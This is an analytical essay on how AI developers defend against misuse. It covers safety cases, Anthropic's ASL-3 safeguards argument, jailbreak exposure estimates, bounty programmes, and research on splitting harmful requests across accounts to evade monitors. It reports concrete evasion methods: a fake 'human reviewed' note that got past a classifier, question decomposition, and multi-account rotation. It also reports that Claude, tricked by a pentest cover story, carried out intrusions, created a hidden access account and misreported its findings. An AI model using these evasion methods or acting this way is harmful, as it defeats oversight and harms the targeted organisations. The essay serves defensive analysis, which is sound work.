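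Feakins, Habli and Morgan also criticise cases that attach evidence directly to a claim without arguing why the evidence is enough. Their example is an earlier AI safety case about cyberattacks, but the entries in the 2025 case that say only "expert assessment" have the same gap. A reader can't tell what the experts considered or what would change their minds. This risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a document exists mainly to approve a decision that managers have already made.

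Redwood Research helped produce the example, but it also published a related worry from Greenblatt. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that asking researchers to write a safety case puts them in the position of defending the model. They would also be under pressure to make the company look good, and the company probably wouldn't stop if they failed to make the case. Greenblatt prefers a risk report, reviewed by independent experts, that collects the evidence for and against danger, including incidents and broken commitments.

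An obvious objection is that a risk report is too lenient on companies. A company controls most of the evidence and can avoid looking for more. A report that finds no compelling evidence of risk can also sound like permission to proceed, even when a failed safety case would sound like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should fall on the company, but he expects companies to respond by writing bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action. He suggests that a risk report could include a safety case and criticism of it. One reader doubted that renaming the document would make researchers more candid.

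The engineers reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case should already gather evidence about risk throughout development. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist of possible defeaters, and one item is whether the company has looked for evidence against its own claim. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the red team looks for evidence against the safeguards and earns more when it succeeds. Nobody has a similar incentive to attack the expert estimates. A company could pay a second group of experts to argue that the estimates are too low, which would probably improve the case more than further red-teaming.

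Clymer has since taken a position close to Greenblatt's. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of experts' opinions, Clymer says that companies could already give high assurance against misuse by novices seeking chemical or biological weapons, because jailbreaks are hard to find and companies can watch black markets and fix weaknesses. Clymer thinks the main benefit of writing a safety case is that it makes researchers think more clearly. But Clymer considers publishing one "more work than it's worth" and for now would rather see companies report the risks they observe.

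## Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 arguments for releasing models with dangerous biology knowledge

Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case for a hypothetical company. In the same month, May 2025, Anthropic had to justify releasing a real model, Claude Opus 4, that might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic added stronger safeguards as a precaution because its tests could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though Anthropic had not established that it was. The company said the first version of these safeguards would almost certainly be imperfect.

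Anthropic made its argument in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, named after the level of protection (ASL-3) that the company applied to the model. Without using equations for risk, Anthropic argued that effective universal jailbreaks would rarely be public, and that it would notice and patch any that were.

### The standard Anthropic set itself

ASL-3 comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules Anthropic (2023) wrote for its own handling of dangerous models. The policy required safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" what a model knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use such a weapon, and then to put significant obstacles in the way.

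This standard is easier to meet than the one in Clymer and colleagues' example, which requires expected harm to stay below a threshold, because an obstacle can be significant and still leave too much risk. Anthropic argues that it cannot confidently estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe or the expected damage because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted attacks. Clymer and colleagues face the same uncertainty but calculate expected harm anyway, using cautious guesses. Anthropic's approach avoids false precision, but it also means the company has no figure at which it would have to withdraw the model.

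Anthropic concedes that the policy could be read more strictly, as requiring safeguards that cover every route to harm or that never fail, but replies that the policy also calls for monitoring and quick repairs, which would make little sense if the safeguards had to be perfect. That seems right. But under the same policy, Anthropic was also asked to show that it would identify and repair jailbreaks promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. This standard is close to Schwartau's rule, and applying it requires knowing how long detection takes. Anthropic's evidence is its repair plan and its retraining tests, which start from a jailbreak it already knows about.

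The public version also leaves out company secrets, unfinished analysis and anything that might help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't publish the details of its threat models or its account of how the safeguards work when Claude runs on another company's computers. Outsiders can therefore follow the argument but can't check its most important assumption, about how much help an attacker needs.

### Dozens of questions over several weeks

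Anthropic assumes that an attacker has a basic scientific or technical education and needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, a view it reached after consulting the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks that don't make the model's answers much worse. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the new safeguards do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as sarin's chemical formula.

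Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might instead get a good plan in one session and spend months carrying it out without the model. It had no confident view of how likely this was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, so a single conversation could make a large difference. This objection is strong for an attacker who already has some laboratory training, but a complete beginner will probably keep running into new problems, which fits Anthropic's assumption better.

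Anthropic also ran a small trial to see how much a working jailbreak would help. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. A third had only internet search, a third had a model without safeguards, and a third had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, while the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search.

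This suggests that getting past the safeguards doesn't always give an attacker the model's full help. The jailbreak group even had an extra day because of early technical problems. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much as this one did. The trial also tested planning over only two or three days, so it can't show how much the jailbreak would help someone who kept asking the model about laboratory problems for months.

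### Six measures and seven threats

Anthropic added six measures to the safeguards it already had:

| Measure | What it involves | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Blocking dangerous requests and answers | Keeping attackers out |
| Access controls | Vetting customers who need the classifiers turned off | Keeping attackers out |
| Offline monitoring | Using stronger classifiers to find jailbreaks in past conversations | Noticing |
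| Bug bounty | Paying outsiders to report universal jailbreaks | Noticing |
| Threat intelligence | Hiring firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys | Noticing |
| Rapid response | Retraining the classifiers or redesigning the defence | Responding |

Account bans are not on the list, although Greenblatt's scheme depends on them. Anthropic can still close accounts, because its older safeguards include enforcing its usage rules, but it does not estimate how quickly it would close them or how much this would delay an attacker. Its argument for release relies mainly on blocking the attacker's technique, which leaves the attacker free to try another one from the same account.

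Anthropic then considers seven ways an attacker might get sustained help:

| Threat | Why Anthropic thinks the risk is limited | What this relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A public universal jailbreak | It is hard to find, and the company will notice and repair it | Blocking, noticing and responding |
| A private jailbreak the attacker discovers | Other people will probably find and report it | Blocking, noticing and responding |
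| A private jailbreak the attacker buys | The seller must avoid everyone who would report it, and the purchase itself is risky | Noticing and responding |
| Abuse of a trusted customer's exemption | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and looks for leaked keys | Vetting and noticing |
| Theft of the model's weights | Most attackers could not get through the security | Blocking |
| A stolen model that someone else shares | Theft is difficult, and Anthropic would try to shut down the copy | Blocking, noticing and responding |
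| Innocent-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | The classifiers are designed to catch them | Blocking |

The last threat is the one Narayanan and Kapoor would worry about most, and Anthropic offers only one defence against it. The bounty rewards people for getting answers to plainly forbidden questions, so it won't reveal someone who never needs to ask one. In tests before release, the classifiers blocked every exchange from an internal trial on planning an attack, 72.3% of items from a virology test, and 64.6% of items from a broader test of weapons-related knowledge. Anthropic did not want to block everything in the last two tests, because the tests leave out the most dangerous questions. But the results mean someone asking about nearby subjects will often get an answer.

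### One day in five to ten

Anthropic considers public jailbreaks, meaning those that an ordinary internet search would find, the most likely threat, and it gives a figure only for them. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". Anthropic gives reasons for this estimate, including the difficulty of finding such jailbreaks and the speed of repairs, but no calculation.

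The share of time exposed depends on two durations:

share of time exposed = exposure / (exposure + gap)

Exposure is how long a jailbreak works after it becomes public. The gap is the time from when it is fixed until the next one appears. Anthropic gives neither, so the durations below are invented to show what its estimate would require.

| Each exposure lasts | Gap for one day in five | Gap for one day in ten |
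|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 days | 9 days |
| 5 days | 20 days | 45 days |
| 10 days | 40 days | 90 days |
| 30 days | 120 days | 270 days |

With five-day exposures, a new jailbreak could become public every few weeks and the estimate would still hold. If a repair took a month, public jailbreaks would have to be much rarer. Exposure also includes the time before Anthropic notices a jailbreak, though that should be short when a search engine can find it.

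The figure has to cover all jailbreaks together. If three unrelated jailbreaks were each available one day in ten, at least one would be available on about 27% of days. The figure doesn't cover private jailbreaks.

Even if the estimate is right, the gaps between jailbreaks would only delay a patient attacker. Suppose jailbreaks are available for five days at a time, with 20-day gaps between them, and the attacker hits a problem on a random day. The attacker has an 80% chance of finding no jailbreak available and would then wait ten days on average, so each problem causes an average delay of eight days. Ten problems that arise at separate times would delay the attacker by about 80 days, or about 200 if the gaps lasted 45 days.

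Many attackers would give up over that time. But an attacker who prepared the questions in advance could ask several dozen during a single exposure and lose very little. The estimate is therefore reassuring only if attackers can't know most of their questions before they start the work.

### Paying people to find the jailbreak first

In 2025 the bounty ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with larger payments for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. The bounty works against a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private only if someone else finds and reports the same weakness before the attacker has had enough help from the model.

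Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 30 days and bounty hunters have a 5% chance each day of finding the same weakness. The attacker has a 21% chance of finishing before the hunters find the weakness. If the repair then takes ten days, the hunters must find it within the first 20 days, and the attacker's chance of finishing rises to 36%. If the hunters' daily chance is only 1%, the attacker's chance rises to 82%. A bounty programme therefore needs many participants who search in different ways, to raise the daily chance of discovery.

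By February 2026, the top payment had risen to $45,000 and more than 100 people a month were taking part, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Participants use special accounts that the company can monitor, and they sign agreements not to disclose what they find. Anthropic also watches for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere, because someone offered twice as much on a black market might not report one.

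Bounty hunters don't find every jailbreak. Thezvi concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 account that UK AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, and doubts that even UK AISI is close to the limit. A well-funded attacker might therefore find a jailbreak that the bounty hunters missed.

Threat intelligence has a different weakness, which is that it can miss jailbreaks. The firms Anthropic hires had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums and markets by February 2026, but Anthropic says it is hard to tell whether there were none or the firms had failed to get into the right ones.

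In 2025 Anthropic also expected few people to look for these jailbreaks, because its classifiers covered a narrow range of subjects and legitimate researchers could apply for exemptions. But according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company later launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months, and then narrowed the classifier to allow more harmless uses. Until Anthropic narrowed it, ordinary biologists had a reason to look for ways around it, and an attacker could have used any methods they shared.

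### Repairs and the 30-day deadline

Anthropic's repair plan allows 1 to 10 days to adjust a defence and longer to build a new one. Government testers found weaknesses that needed each kind of repair. Material could get past an early classifier if it included a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this weakness. A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges led the company to restructure its safeguards.

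When something undermines the whole argument, such as public jailbreaks becoming common or attackers turning out to need less help, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a separate deadline of 30 days to investigate and take corrective action. This period is about as long as the grace period in Clymer and colleagues' example, and it starts only when the company learns of the problem. Anthropic's list of possible actions includes stronger classifiers and bigger bounties but not withdrawing the model, and the company does not commit to any action on the list.

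### OpenAI's test for release

OpenAI had revised its own rules a month earlier, and predicted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a "Critical" model, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release.

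The framework's question is how likely severe harm is once the safeguards are in place. In principle, this is a better question than whether the obstacles are significant, because everything that reduces the harm counts towards the answer, including monitoring, bans and repairs.

Much depends on who decides what "sufficiently" means. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan's worry about paper safety applies here because the company that wants to release a model also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

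OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent supports its case better than its untested belief that bans would have stopped the British testers.

OpenAI's "Critical" rule became relevant in 2026, when Astra reached that level for cybersecurity. Monitoring customers cannot make a model safe during development, because it has no customers yet. GPT-5.6 was at the High level for biology and chemistry, where OpenAI can argue that monitoring customers reduces the risk.

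### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and replaced the safeguards report with regular risk reports covering all its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the old policy pushed the company to build stronger safeguards. It also says that one company probably can't achieve some of the later goals alone, such as stopping misuse by governments.

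The first of the new reports changed several parts of the 2025 argument:

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline monitoring | One of six measures | Given less priority |
| An attacker finding a private universal jailbreak | "Unlikely" | "Plausible" |
| Ordinary repairs | 1 to 10 days | No time given |
| Corrective action if the argument weakens | Within 30 days | No deadline given |
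| Overall risk | No rating | "Very low but not negligible" |

The most important change is to offline monitoring, which Anthropic's 2024 plan had included as a way to find new jailbreaks. By 2026 Anthropic had found this not "actionable enough to prioritize", and it doesn't explain further. As a result, biology misuse by someone with a private jailbreak became harder to notice, because only monitoring examines what customers are doing, while the bounty and the forum searches are meant to find techniques.

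The new policy still allows an argument based on detection. It recommends that developers restrict what models do, act quickly on violations, or both, provided that attackers can't reliably get around these measures for long. In April, Anthropic finished an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for more capable attackers seeking new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" groups with moderate resources, while the revised one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The change made the rule more lenient just as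 Anthropic's models were approaching the old limit, though the company may have had good reasons for it.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) roughly estimated the risk from these new weapons, although the company had said in 2025 that it could not confidently quantify catastrophic risk. According to thezvi's description, each capable group has a 1–10% chance of trying to build one, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful group has a 5–20% chance per decade of using the weapon or releasing it by accident. Multiplying the highest figures gives a 1 in 500 chance per decade for each group. Anthropic's own overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, and the high estimate would fit about ten groups.

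A 400-fold range accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to help much in deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. The figures also don't separate the risk that Claude adds from the risk that would exist without it. Thezvi thinks several of the figures are too low, partly because Anthropic itself cites evidence that some secret weapons programmes already exist.

### How the one-in-five estimate held up

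Anthropic checked its estimate in February 2026. It knew of no public universal jailbreak in the roughly nine months since it introduced the new classifiers in May 2025. But the private jailbreaks reported by bounty hunters and other testers had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still fixing the latest one.

If exposures are short, Anthropic's record of 270 days without a public jailbreak is better than the estimate required. The estimate allows safeguards to be broken one day in ten. With five-day exposures, that means average gaps of 45 days, and the chance of seeing no public jailbreak in 270 days would be about 0.2%, assuming jailbreaks appear at random. But if repairs take 30 days, the average gap can be 270 days, and the chance rises to 37%. Anthropic doesn't say how long its repairs took, so the record can't rule out rare but long exposures.

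The estimate held because the known jailbreaks stayed private. If a bounty hunter had posted one online before reporting it, anyone could have used it during the slow repairs. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic described misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The radio station WDBO (2026) reported that the cases included people who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases don't show how many attempts Anthropic missed.

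### Eleven months with the filters off

The August report also disclosed a safeguard failure that did not involve a jailbreak. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where paid outside workers test its models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced 133 million exchanges.

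In 2025 Anthropic said it would treat a failure of its output classifiers as somewhat worse than the release of a universal jailbreak. It expected such failures to be rare, but the safeguards were off for these workers every day for eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, often too loosely to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about, and Anthropic now thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The February estimate was still correct about public jailbreaks, but Anthropic had left these platforms out of it.

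Anthropic later had a model search everything the workers had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse. This makes serious harm unlikely, although the search could have missed a well-disguised conversation. Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and said that discovering this gap made it more likely that others like it existed.

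In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers to block dangerous biology content. The flaw stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which then contained the incident within 90 minutes.

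## Misuse spread over many accounts

How much a ban delays an attacker depends mainly on how easily the attacker can get another account. Greenblatt's formula for the chance of catching an attacker assumes that a ban removes the person and not just the account, but an attacker with ten accounts can keep using the other nine after one is banned.

Extra accounts also make an attacker harder to notice, because a harmful project can often be split into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Instead of asking ChatGPT directly how to build a bomb, the bomber had asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A company that sees those questions together has some reason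 to worry, but if three accounts had asked one question each, it would first have had to work out that they belonged to the same person.

### Harmless pieces of a forbidden question

To measure how much splitting helps, Brown and colleagues made a set of 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-protected models usually refuse and small downloadable models usually get wrong. The attacker, one of those small models, breaks each question into several innocent-looking ones, asks the protected model those, and uses the replies to pick an answer. The table gives the share of the 50 questions the attacker got right, counting a refusal as a wrong answer.

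| Protected model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

Jailbreaks worked much less well on GPT-5 than on the older models, but splitting a harmful request into smaller pieces still worked about half the time. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the pieces, so its training did block some of them.

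The small model got about 30% right with no help, so GPT-5's help accounts for only part of the 51%. A larger downloadable model, Qwen3-235B, got 73% right both with and without GPT-5's help. Splitting a task therefore matters most when the hosted model is much more capable than any model the attacker can download.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a filter could tell pieces of forbidden questions from pieces of ordinary biology questions. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a filter rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. A filter trained on examples of each attack scored 0.89 on jailbreaks but only 0.76 on split questions.

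Their defence keeps a file of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries, however old, and a language model reads them together. A long run of harmless questions doesn't push these queries out, as it would if the file kept only the latest ones. Using the file raised the small filter's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, from 0.71 to 0.86.

Even so, only 13% of the defence's flags were correct when it was set to catch 90% of harmful users and one in 100 of those users' queries was harmful. The other 87%, which Brown and colleagues call a false positive rate, is the share of flags that were mistaken, not the share of innocent users who were flagged. A company could reasonably send such flags to a reviewer, but if it automatically banned everyone flagged, it would ban about seven innocent users for every attacker.

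The defence also works only if the company knows which queries came from the same user.

### Linking accounts during an attack

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by the same researcher, drops that assumption. The researchers built an attack in which a supervising model splits up a hacking exercise and gives each piece to a separate GPT-5.2 agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Each agent works through a different account and sees what looks like ordinary engineering work.

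The supervisor, a downloadable model called gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard exercises alone and about 37% with these disguised helpers. A monitor that read one agent's work at a time caught only about a fifth of the attacks. At the same setting, it caught nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation. A better supervisor model, GLM-5, solved 90% of the exercises with or without the helpers, so a strong attacker gained little, as in the biology test.

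The new defence links related activity as it happens:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar content.
3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar activity from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close.
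4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious excerpts and discards duplicates.
5. If the new request is suspicious enough, or the cluster has gathered enough suspicious excerpts from different sessions, a language model reads the excerpts together and decides whether to refuse the request.

An agent may finish its part of an attack in minutes, in which case a review the next morning would be too late. Comparing a request with a limited number of cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Only a few requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic is hardly delayed.

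To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless conversations:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.47% |

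Linking accounts clearly helps, but the monitor still misses a third of attacks in the harder test. It also refuses requests in 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 of the 27,200 that were mixed with 272 harmful ones. By comparison, Anthropic's latest biology classifiers refuse only 0.05% of traffic. A real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the advantage over the ordinary monitor shrank as harmless traffic grew.

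An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses even one of its harmful requests. The other accounts can keep operating, so the company still has to find and close them. The cluster gives investigators a list of accounts to check, though some may belong to people who simply work on similar software.

The monitor also catches attacks sooner. At a setting that caught 85% of attacks in the harder test, its detection time was 25 attacker turns, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68%. But Brown and colleagues count a missed attack as detected on its last turn, so these figures understate the detection time for any attack that would have gone unnoticed.

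Six red-teamers who knew exactly how the system worked then spent two months attacking it through 1,159 user IDs. They exposed weaknesses in how it grouped requests and how long it kept doubtful ones, and the team changed the design. People searching for a jailbreak tend to reuse variations of the same attempt, and the red-teamers unexpectedly found that the monitor became more likely to flag these variations as they built up across sessions, even under different user IDs. The monitor is therefore a promising defence against automated searches like UK AISI's, even if an attacker divides the queries among many accounts.

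### What another account costs

A rate limit can force an attacker to run several accounts at once. If the company bans none of them, the number is:

accounts needed = requests / (daily cap × days available)

If each account is capped at 20 answers a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 answers within 10 days needs 1,000 / (20 × 10) = 5 accounts. An attacker with 50 days needs only one. A cap therefore hinders attackers most when they are in a hurry.

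Bans add to the number. If the company closes each account after 50 answers on average, the same project uses up 20 accounts, about five at a time. What this costs the attacker depends on the price of each replacement, for which the table uses invented figures:

| Cost of each account | 5 accounts, no bans | 20 accounts, each banned after 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $100 | $400 |
| $500 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
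| $2,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Only the last combination would cost the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case more than their $30,000 budget. The company needs both frequent bans and expensive accounts to raise the cost that high, since a banned user loses little if a new account costs $20.

A company can make misuse over many accounts more expensive by raising its prices, but every honest customer then pays as much as the attacker pays for each account. Payment and identity checks are better targeted. A payment check that rejects cards linked to banned users doesn't affect most honest customers, but the attacker has to find a new card each time. For an identity check, an honest customer spends a few minutes and gives up some privacy, usually once, while the attacker needs another person's identity for every account. Brown and colleagues (2025) add that opening and switching between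 many accounts may itself look unusual enough to detect.

Attackers can avoid all of these checks by stealing access from a customer who has already passed them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To stop this, the provider has to notice that the customer's behaviour has changed.

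Tight caps are also hard on ordinary users. An agent working on one programming job may send hundreds of requests, so a cap of 20 a day would make it useless. If 2% of a chatbot's million daily users want more than 20 answers, the cap would interrupt 20,000 people a day, while the attacker would need only four extra accounts to get around it. A company could cap only requests about sensitive subjects, which would affect far fewer people, but if an attacker split a project into harmless-looking requests, those might not count towards the limit.

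### Twenty thousand accounts at once

The best public evidence on how many accounts an organised group can run comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges:

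| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

None of the three had publicly answered the accusation when TechInformed reported it.

The companies reached Claude through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

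Anthropic linked the accounts mostly through evidence other than the text of the requests. It compared IP addresses and request metadata, and other companies had seen the same groups on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The text also helped, because thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, stand out even when each looks ordinary.

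Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but it does not say how long any of the campaigns had gone unnoticed. The campaigns were also much easier to see than most dangerous misuse would be, because an attacker who needs 1,000 answers would send less than 0.01% as much traffic as they did. The case is good evidence about the supply of fake accounts but weak evidence that a company would notice a small group using them.

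A lone novice could not build a network of 20,000 accounts but might not need to, because the proxy services sell access to others. An identity check would then identify the reseller, if anyone, and a ban could cut off a dozen customers while leaving the attacker free to buy from another service. Anthropic found one such account whose customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic had to separate several people using one account, rather than link several accounts to one person as it usually would.

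A rate limit can affect two large networks differently, as later campaigns show. Anthropic says a campaign by Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. With a cap of 20 exchanges per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 150,000 accounts to reach that peak. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six per account per day, so the same cap would hardly have affected it.

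Without the technical and payment evidence, a company would have only the requests to examine. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested detectors for this case by inserting simulated distillation campaigns of 50 accounts into real chat logs. The detectors compared groups of accounts with groups of ordinary users from earlier weeks. On 17 weeks of logs that Khilar had not used to design the detectors, they caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%.

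However, the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in these tests. On a service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%, and Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or less. Innocent groups also coordinate, and a customer testing a model from ten accounts looked just like a distiller.

Reading requests was more useful for extending links that the company already had. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96–100% of all its accounts, though the method was also given the campaign's size and used thresholds set with hindsight. A company might therefore find a few accounts through a shared payment card, then use their requests to find most of the rest. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, that monitoring requests alone cannot both stop misuse split across accounts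 and spare ordinary users if attackers can use accounts that nobody can link and try again after each refusal.

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans those who fail. This spares most customers the check, but Anthropic has to notice the abuse first.

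### What a count of bans leaves out

Anthropic bans far more accounts than the 24,000 in its February announcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million for July to December 2025. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) cover the two previous half-years, and the July 2026 update of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the next:

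| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

These figures count accounts, not people. The 1.45 million bans could represent 1.45 million people banned once each, or 145,000 people banned ten times each. Someone who returns undetected after a ban isn't counted again. The bans also cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so most may have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

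The nearly eightfold rise in early 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have become better at finding bad accounts, or the same people may have opened more of them. Reversals don't measure how many bans were mistaken either, because only about 3.5% of bans were appealed. Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the appealed bans, up from one in 30 in the previous half-year.

Some banned users come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, including for work on making a virus spread more easily. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities. A user OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had also opened a second account.

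A safety case would be more useful if it included how long banned users take to return and how long they last before the next ban. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days of help, the company takes six days to detect and ban each account, and opening a replacement takes a day. The attacker uses four accounts and finishes in 23 days, so the three bans add only three days. If each return took ten days, the same bans would add 30 days. A company could estimate both times by banning its own red-teamers and asking them to get back in.

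## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Brown and colleagues' experiment, in which a supervising model gave disguised pieces of an attack to separate agents, closely resembles a real attack on about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run programs. The company concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the main source on the attack, confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

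### What Claude did and what people did

The operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The software gave these jobs to many copies of Claude, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also said they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Together, the splitting and the cover story got past Claude's refusal training.

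Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs that security testers use. What was new was how much of the work Claude did with them. Anthropic estimates 80–90% of the hands-on work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. It gives typical times for two stages:

| Stage | Claude's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
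| Copying a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

While copying the database, Claude also created a hidden account so that the attackers could return.

Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic thinks this unreliability is still an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

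### A timeline without a beginning

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Attackers first use Claude for the campaign | Not published |
| First successful intrusion | Not published |
| Anthropic detects the activity | Mid-September 2025 |
| Anthropic investigates, bans accounts, and tells victims and authorities | Over the next ten days |
| Victims finish removing the intruders | Not published |
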